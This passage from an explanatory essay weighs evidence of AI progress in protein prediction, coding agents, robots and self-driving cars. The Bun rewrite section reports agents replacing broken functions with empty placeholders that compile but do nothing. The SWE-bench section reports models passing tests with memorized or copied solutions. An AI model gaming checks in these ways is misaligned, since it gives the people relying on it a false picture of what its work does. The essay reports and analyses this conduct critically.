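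Most groups in that round used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for complexes, or AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024 and which also handles other molecules. The best groups beat the standard versions partly by generating huge numbers of models and choosing among them. Choosing the best of n attempts in this way is not deceptive if the program can pick out its best attempt without seeing the answer. The leading groups were not especially good at picking their best models, and their advantage shrank when the assessors counted only the first model each group submitted.

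Prediction was less advanced in other areas. The organisers call immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a major failure area for current methods. For RNA, deep learning was usually no better than older approaches, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known. Predictions of small molecules bound to proteins, which drug designers need, were often less accurate than experiments. Tests of moving structures were still expanding in 2026, and some compare predictions with imprecise experimental data because no exact answer exists.

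CASP17 held its conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announces several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects from their combined output. The report is based on information from the supercomputer center and gives only rankings. Some team comes first in every round, including those in the decade of little progress, so these results don't indicate whether the plateau has ended.

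The plateau also coincided with a change in who was working on the problem. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google has broken up the AlphaFold team. Some members moved to work on Google's Gemini models or to its drug-discovery company, and others left, including John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. AlQuraishi's point about DeepMind's arrival also applies to its departure. A rate of progress measured while an exceptional team is working on a problem may not last after the team has gone.

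### Familiar and unfamiliar molecules

CASP's organisers add that the predictions of bound molecules were weakest when little similar data was available. A blind test keeps only the exact answers out of a program's training data, so a high score can still depend on close relatives of those answers. For example, if 80 of 100 test complexes resembled known ones, a program that got 90 per cent of those right and 30 per cent of the other 20 would score 78 per cent overall. A chemist working on a new kind of target should expect a success rate closer to 30 per cent.

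Separating the two groups requires many new structures, and CASP has only a limited number per round. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, along with its own open model. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, presents the collection as a way to evaluate programs of this kind. The structures can test performance on new material only for models trained before the release, since later models may have been trained on them.

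For complexes between proteins, AlphaFold's own confidence estimates provide some protection against relying on wrong predictions. A program that often fails on unfamiliar cases is still useful if it assigns them low confidence. The organisers regard entrants' confidence estimates for their own protein models as consistently reliable, but they began testing such estimates for RNA and bound drugs only in 2026.

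### Use in laboratories and drug development

The clearest effects are on the work of finding structures. Besides the membrane protein that Lupas's group had failed to solve for almost a decade, the Oxford account describes another that a German laboratory had worked on for about two years and then solved in hours with AlphaFold 2's models. Both are striking cases that people chose to retell after the contest, so they show that the program can save years of work but not how often it does.

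Experimenters had determined about 170,000 protein structures in the fifty years before AlphaFold 2 appeared. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions, roughly 1,500 times as many. The database's builders have also added almost two million high-confidence predictions of protein complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. Both totals count predictions whether or not anyone has used them.

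Drug companies have given a more telling sign that these models are useful by paying for an alternative to AlphaFold 3. DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and later allowed only certain non-commercial uses. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how pharmaceutical firms came to fund OpenFold, a project AlQuraishi co-founded that builds open versions of these programs. The firms get early access and a say in its priorities. They evidently expect such models to help them, but their spending doesn't show how many drugs will result or how much sooner drugs will be developed.

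Claims about drug development are vaguer. Engadget describes AlphaFold as accelerating drug discovery, and the Tianjin centre's chief scientist told Xinhua that his team's models had made substantial progress in antibody screening. Neither gave a figure. Even a perfect prediction of a protein's structure removes only one of the delays. If finding the structure takes one year of a ten-year project, predicting it instantly shortens the project by 10 per cent, and researchers must still test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients.

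## Code: finished programs, test scores and developers' output

The top protein-prediction groups of 2024 generated huge numbers of structures but were not especially good at picking out the best one. Programmers have an advantage because they can run a program and check its output.

### When a machine picks the winner

In February 2022 DeepMind introduced AlphaCode, which writes programs for programming contests. Contestants usually get a written problem with a few sample inputs and correct outputs, and the organisers then run each entry on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains that the system generated a very large number of candidate programs for each problem, then filtered and clustered them down to a small set. It performed at about the level of the median competitor. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) reports that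 its average rank was within the top 54.3 per cent of more than 5,000 contestants.

Generating many programs and filtering them automatically is best of n on a very large scale. Picking the best of many takes for a promotional film is also best of n, but the person who picked the take doesn't come with the product. An automatic filter still works when a customer brings a new problem, so the customer receives the winning program and pays for the computing time spent on the others.

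How much the filter adds depends on how good the check is. If one candidate in a thousand is correct, a batch of 1,000 contains at least one correct program 63 per cent of the time, and a batch of 10,000 almost always does. With a perfect check, a model that fails 99.9 per cent of the time can therefore become a reliable system. But if the check also passes one faulty program in a hundred, only about 9 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. Few programmers have a nearly perfect check like the one proof-checking software gives mathematicians.

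Researchers measure this kind of success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes every test. The usual way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, and *PythonSaga* (2024) writes out the formula. If a model generates n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

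where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all failures, and the final score is the average over all problems. For example, if two of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 20 per cent. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to draw five programs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. Putting the observed 20 per cent into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ would give 67 per cent, and the Codex paper found that this shortcut consistently gives too low a figure.

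A user can expect the pass@5 rate of 78 per cent only with tests as good as the benchmark's. A user without tests has to trust a single program, so the relevant figure is 20 per cent.

### Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. In its best-known video, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelance site Upwork, installing and running a machine-learning project without human help. Viewers could not independently check whether the result was what the client had asked for. The developer Carl Brown then tried the job himself. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, he finished in 36 minutes and said that Devin had spent six hours on it and failed. If he is right, the video was weaker evidence than the translation demonstration of 1954, in which the machine did perform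 its task.

Answer.AI, which regularly tries out AI tools for developers, then tested Devin on its own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists 20 tasks, with 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Two of the three successes were the team's initial tasks, so anyone who had stopped there would have seen no failures. The testers could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. Failures also wasted a lot of time. One tester spent several hours on Devin's attempt at a feature, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

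An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one complete success, one partial success and a bill of $212. Across the two trials, Devin fully succeeded on 4 of 30 tasks, or 13 per cent. Cognition had claimed a score of 13.86 per cent on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, when it launched Devin. That score was clearly a better guide than the video, although the close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and the trials were small.

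Four months later the Liquid AI engineer was much more impressed. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. The limit was about five because a person still had to finish Devin's work. The engineer also liked to start two or three copies on different approaches and keep the best result, which is best-of-n selection with a human judge. The change of opinion suggests that the product, or the engineer's skill in using it, had improved. But "three to five interns" is not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the earlier one in ten.

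### A compiler with a reference copy

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 *agents* write one for the language C. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools as it goes. Carlini reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

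Because C is decades old, Carlini could use existing test suites and GCC, a widely used free compiler, instead of defining what a correct C compiler does. GCC became essential when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini wrote a test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in those files, and compiling more of them with GCC narrowed it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Developers can use this method only when a working version of the program they want already exists.

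No person guided the agents step by step, but Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and feedback around them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. He calls the work a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. But a model trained on public code has very probably seen other compilers, so the project did not test whether it could invent one. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and thought the compiler looked like a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

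Carlini also listed defects that a viewer of the demonstration video could not have known about. The compiler uses GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of producing a program, were still unreliable, and the video used GCC's. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler's output is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.

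Carlini's most useful evidence about pace is his comparison with earlier models, since he had set the same project for the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The comparison has no scores, however, and the new method of running agents in teams may explain some of the last step. Carlini also wrote that he had not expected the result to be "anywhere near possible so early in 2026". His surprise is better evidence of speed than the public's, because he works at the developer and had tested each model himself.

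### Translating half a million lines

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in the programming language Zig, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he converted it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model at a time. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

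The project's most striking number, 535,496 lines, is the size of the old program. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same architecture and behaviour, so the old code served as a nearly complete specification for the new code. He also had a very large test suite, which made more than a million individual checks on each of the main operating systems. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Hardly any new product starts with such a detailed specification or such a large test suite.

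Sumner supervised closely too. He spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and adjusted their instructions. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Automatic selection keeps whatever passes the check, and this check was too weak until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

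He merged the new version on 14 May, after it had passed every test on six platforms, but the tests had missed at least 19 new bugs. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line did necessary work inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs. The rewrite and later work also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the Rust version in June. Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. When Sumner wrote his account on 8 July, the new Bun was available for testing but did not yet have a stable release. The 11 days therefore cover only the time taken to pass the tests, and a finished product took at least several weeks longer.

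Carlini and Sumner give much stronger evidence than the Devin video because outsiders can inspect the code and use the programs. Together they show that by early 2026 agents could do very large programming jobs when a precise definition of success already existed. A forecaster interested in new software needs to know how much of the work comes with such a definition.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

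SWE-bench, the benchmark that Cognition cited, is meant to measure more ordinary programming. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was at the time, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the tests for the new behaviour succeed and the older tests still pass. The model isn't shown any of the tests. When the benchmark was launched in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96 per cent of the problems.

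Many of the original problems were vague or had faulty tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, under the name SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this version was 80.9 per cent. Models had clearly improved enormously, but the rise from 2 to 81 per cent can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because the second score comes from a cleaner set of problems. The latest six months were harder to interpret, because the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. This could have meant that progress was slowing or that the benchmark was running out of problems that a model could fairly solve.

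OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected patches that worked.

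The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are naturally more likely to be flawed. The 82 flawed problems are 16 per cent of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a lower share of 5 to 10 per cent. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were fair, the highest score a model could reach without cheating would be about 84 per cent, and a record of 80.9 per cent would leave almost no room for improvement.

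Some models, however, solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem, and all three could reproduce some descriptions or fixes word for word. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, did so when given only a problem's identification number.

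Faulty tests that were too strict therefore lowered models' scores, while contamination raised them by letting models recall answers. The 31 near-impossible problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the entire gain over the previous six months. Earlier models may also have solved some of them, so the gain could still be real, but it's impossible to tell from the score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose problems were longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of the whole set, put the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 per cent.

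If 30 per cent of the problems had been impossible, no model could have honestly scored more than 70. One possible explanation for the score of 80.3 is that some of the broken problems were too easy, because their tests let incomplete patches pass. OpenAI's human reviewers found this flaw in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed unstated requirements or known them from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. The rise of 57 points in eight months probably includes a lot of real progress, but measuring how much would require scoring the old and new models again on the sound problems.

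### Passing the tests and being accepted

Tests measure whether code works in the cases they cover. The people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. The research group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review any contribution. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

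The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses that figure as the baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

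METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

The study is good evidence that the benchmark scores overstated the level of useful work, but weak evidence that they overstated its growth. The scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Some difference would be expected even if maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches. A rise in the score from 40 to 80 would then go with a rise in acceptance from 20 to 40, so both would double, but acceptance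 would gain half as many points.

### What developers produced

METR measured AI's usefulness to developers more directly in 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent). At the time, the best models could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

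METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18 per cent for developers returning from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for new recruits.

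METR considers the new data only very weak evidence for the size of any improvement, so the change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

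This selection effect is the opposite of the one in a demonstration, because it leaves out AI's successes rather than its failures. Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI then reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 per cent. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial finds no saving. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

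Studies of output avoid this problem because they don't ask anyone to give up AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that it raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Both figures are compatible with rapid technical progress, because writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them with users and prepare the release. If coding takes 36 per cent of a project's time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

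1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) = 1.3

which would produce 30 per cent more releases. The 36 per cent is chosen to fit, and 180 per cent is the top of a range, so this shows only that the two numbers can agree. Under the same assumptions, code that took no time at all to write would raise output by just 56 per cent, unless AI also sped up the other work. The Liquid AI engineer had met the same limit, since one person could finish the work of only about five copies of Devin.

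METR's first trial ended in June 2025, almost a year before Sumner started his port with a much newer model, so the slowdown it found cannot disprove his result. Bun would never have attempted the port without AI, so the three engineer-years it would have taken by hand measure the difficulty of the work, not how much extra software Bun's team would produce in an ordinary year.

Even for a developer who uses the latest tools, the time saved is not proportional to the agent's reliability, because failed attempts also take time. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20. If the agent succeeds 15 per cent of the time, as Devin did in Answer.AI's trial, a developer who tries it first and does the task by hand when it fails will need 96.5 minutes on average, which is longer than doing every task by hand. At a 50 per cent success rate the average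 is 65 minutes, and at 90 per cent it is 29. The agent saves time only if it succeeds more than about 22 per cent of the time. Below that rate, models can improve a great deal without saving any time, and a forecaster who looked only at developers' output would miss the progress.

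## Robots and self-driving cars: from one success to dependable work

Robots and self-driving cars have to succeed far more often than coding agents before anyone can rely on them, because their failures can do physical harm. When a coding agent fails, the developer loses some time and throws the code away, but a household robot may break a glass and a self-driving car may kill someone. Yet most of what the public sees of robots is video of single successes.

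### Who is moving the arms

A robot on film may be *autonomous*, choosing its movements based on what its sensors detect. It may be replaying a fixed routine, as many dancing robots do. Or a person elsewhere may be controlling it, which is called *teleoperation* and is usually done through a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. A robot can also combine these, for example by balancing on its own while a person directs its hands.

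Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks for guests and played rock, paper, scissors at an event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024), which cited people familiar with the matter, employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, though the robots walked without outside control. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention the operators on the webcast. He had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software.

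One investor, Gene Munster, said he had been fooled but that the event still gave a "window into the potential around these products". He had a point about the hardware, since the robots could pour a drink when a person made the decisions. But the film would have looked about the same whether the software was one year or ten years from replacing that person, so its likelihood ratio on that question was close to 1. The robots' walking was better evidence of progress, because people had carried an early prototype on stage in 2022.

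Musk has since described other displays as autonomous, calling a martial-arts video "AI, not tele-operated" (Fortune, 2025). Even if he is right, a martial-arts routine doesn't test whether a robot can handle objects it has never seen.

The robot maker 1X was more open about its operators. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) launched a $20,000 home humanoid on 28 October 2025 and promised autonomous operation in a heading. They claimed that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores it didn't know, owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide it. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter spent a day with NEO, a person in a headset controlled every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

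SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press test, the NEO robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was making all the decisions, so better software alone may not make the robot quick, although the headset controls probably caused some of the delay. Lights in place of NEO's ears change colour when an operator is connected, which is more reliable than any other clue a viewer could look for.

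In June 2026 the software company Qualia posted a film of a humanoid washing dishes in a kitchen. The caption described models that make a robot work "on the floor, not in a demo". After viewers questioned the film, founder Fabian Kerj replied that "the humanoid is not a real robot" (Tangermann, *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot*). He said that Qualia builds training infrastructure, not hardware, but did not explain how the company had made the film.

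| What a film may hide | Clues to look for | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Delays before replies, human gestures, vague wording about "AI" | A clear statement of who controlled what, or a test with outside connections cut |
| Speeded-up playback | People, water or falling objects that move too fast | A clock in the shot, or a stated playback speed |
| Discarded takes | Cuts just before or after the robot grips something | The number of attempts, or an unbroken film of all of them |
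| A rehearsed setting | Bare surfaces, and objects that are always in the same place | A visitor who brings new objects and rearranges the room |
| Computer-generated footage | Hands that pass through objects, mismatched shadows, unnamed hardware | A live test in front of independent witnesses |

Playback speed is the easiest to check. A spoon takes about 0.45 seconds to fall from a worktop one metre high, which is about 11 frames at 25 frames a second. If it lands after five or six frames, the video is running at double speed. The other clues can expose a trick, but their absence doesn't rule one out, especially as generated video improves.

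### Ten successes in ten

Even an honest film of every attempt is weak evidence of reliability if there were only a few. A robot that fails with probability f on each independent trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 per cent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

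After ten successes in ten attempts, f, the upper limit on the failure rate, is about 26 per cent. A robot that ruins about one shirt in four would still produce a perfect record of ten about one time in twenty. A hundred successes in a row lower the limit to 3 per cent, and three hundred lower it to 1 per cent. If the developer films twenty batches of ten and publishes the best, a robot that fails 26 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one perfect batch.

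Household chores also consist of many steps, and the success rates of those steps multiply, like those of the details in a long image prompt. A robot that gets each of twenty steps right 95 per cent of the time completes the whole chore only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the chore 82 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the robot can't recover from a failure. If it notices each failure and can try the step once more, its success rate per step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and it completes the twenty-step chore 95 per cent of the time. Trying again works after dropping a sock, but not after breaking a glass. A video that includes a mistake and a recovery may therefore be better evidence of useful ability than one with no mistakes.

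*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared robot programs trained on many tasks with programs trained on one, in about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The researchers randomised the order of the real trials, and the people running them did not know which program was in control. The broadly trained programs needed a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task.

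They generally ran 50 real trials of each program on each task. If two programs each succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so only a gap of about 20 points or more is clear evidence that one is better. With ten trials each, the gap would have to be about 44 points. Much of the apparent progress between robot videos could be chance differences of this size.

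The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest led by Stanford researchers, gives an idea of how well robots can do longer chores, though only in simulation. The winning program scored 26 per cent across 50 household activities, a figure that includes failures and gives partial credit for unfinished work. If the organisers repeat the contest with the same activities, comparing the two scores will also give a rate of progress.

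### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025 and again in April 2026, over the same distance of 21.1 kilometres.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 102 |
| Finishers | 6 (30%) | 47 (46%) |
| Winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a human runner | Navigated autonomously |

ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) gives both winning times, and Caras y Caretas' *Sorprendente* is the source for the 2026 finishers. Some of the 2025 results are less certain. The Star's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that four of 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit, but Asia Times gives the third-placed robot a time of 4 hours 50 minutes. Both can be right only if they treat penalties or official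 times differently.

People helped the robots a great deal in the first race. Fortune reports that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, fell once, used three batteries and followed a runner who wore a signalling device on his back. Its makers said they used one robot throughout, while other teams swapped theirs several times.

In the 2026 race, about 40 per cent of the robots navigated autonomously. People steered the rest, and the organisers multiplied those robots' times by 1.2. A remote-controlled robot from the phone maker Honor crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The multiplier raised its time to about 58 minutes, so an autonomous Honor robot won.

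李 (2026) reports that the rules allowed autonomous robots to get help in only four kinds of situation. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) says that the winner fell near the finish and continued after staff adjusted it. ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026) says that it was the remote-controlled robot that fell. Honor entered several robots under the name Lightning, which may explain the confusion. If the ECNS account is right, the record run was not unaided.

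The winning time fell by a factor of 3.2. Part of this came from a new competitor, Honor. Baptista and Chen report that it had spent a year developing a robot with long legs and liquid cooling. A field of 102 teams is also more likely than a field of 20 to include an exceptional one. The 2025 winner offers a fairer comparison. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) reports that the same model finished in 1 hour 15 minutes, so its time fell by a factor of about 2.1. This is strong evidence of fast progress in running, even allowing for upgrades to the model.

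The evidence on reliability is weaker. The share of teams that finished rose from 30 to 46 per cent, but with only 20 teams in the first race, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. The two shares are also not fully comparable, because the time limit was stricter in 2026 and many new teams used standard robots. Autonomous robots finished nearly as often as the others, at roughly 44 per cent compared with 48 per cent.

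A forecaster also cannot simply extend the trend in winning times, because another improvement by a factor of 3.2 would require a robot to average 80 kilometres an hour in 2027.

### From running to handling

A robot that runs a half-marathon without falling takes about 10,500 successful steps, if each step covers two metres. That record gives 95 per cent confidence that its chance of falling is below 0.03 per cent per step. A twenty-step chore needs far less reliability per step. But the running steps are nearly identical, and in each one the robot has to stay upright and move forward.

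*Manipulation*, the handling of objects, varies much more than running does. A robot that clears a table has to judge where each object is, how heavy and slippery it is, and how hard to grip it. Developers can train a robot to run in simulation, where falls do no damage, but soft cloth and sliding contact are harder to simulate accurately. A forecaster can therefore learn little about manipulation from the race. Brooks similarly warned against inferring general competence from one performance.

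Some of the progress does transfer. The Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told Baptista and Chen that racing helps develop reliable structures and cooling, which industrial robots also need. But the experts they consulted thought the skills shown in the race would not lead to widespread industrial use, which requires dexterity and perception. Five months later, International Business Times UK's *China Can Build Kung FU Robots* (2026) still described unfamiliar objects and changing surroundings as a major barrier.

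Vargas (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Home robots can already walk* about NEO, whose hands have touch sensors and can control their force but still need reliable autonomy. Software for controlling the whole body is improving too. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips and adapt to a new machine within hours. But DeepMind's own figures show that the robots are slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Repeated tests of those tasks are much better evidence than race times for forecasting when robots will do housework.

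### The longest record: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from a first success to a dependable service, since impressive demonstrations of them go back about forty years. In 1986 a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In July 1995 two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. Its computer steered for about 98 per cent of the 2,850 miles, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes.

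Even at 98 per cent, a person had to steer for about 50 miles. The figure also covers only steering, mostly on highways. A car that carries passengers without a driver has to deal with junctions, pedestrians and roadworks with nobody ready to take over.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran a series of public races. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered a little over 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in November 2007 six completed a 60-mile course with traffic in a mock town. The vehicles improved far more in the nineteen months after the first race than its results suggested, but anyone who expected the same pace of improvement on city streets would have predicted robotaxis much too early.

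In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. He recalled in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, usually with a safety driver in the car, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

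| Starting point | Years to paid rides (2018) | Years to public rides without a safety driver (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's truck, 1986 | 32 | 34 |
| Navlab's journey, 1995 | 23 | 25 |
| First finishers in DARPA's desert race, 2005 | 13 | 15 |
| Karpathy's ride, about 2014 | 4 | 6 |

The interval ranges from 4 to 34 years, depending on which demonstration it is measured from. It is shortest for Karpathy's ride, which took place on ordinary city streets in an early version of the eventual product. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of the final job a demonstration covers before applying an interval from another technology.

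These intervals also come from a company that succeeded. General Motors' Cruise had 400 vehicles in San Francisco in 2023 but ended its robotaxi work in December 2024, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021. Neither company's demonstrations led to a lasting service, so an average interval that leaves them out is too optimistic.

### The miles needed to prove safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for ten successes in ten applies here too, with each mile as a trial. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the American rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at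 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Human drivers at the national rate would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and about a quarter of the time they would have none by luck. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not be enough to show that Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

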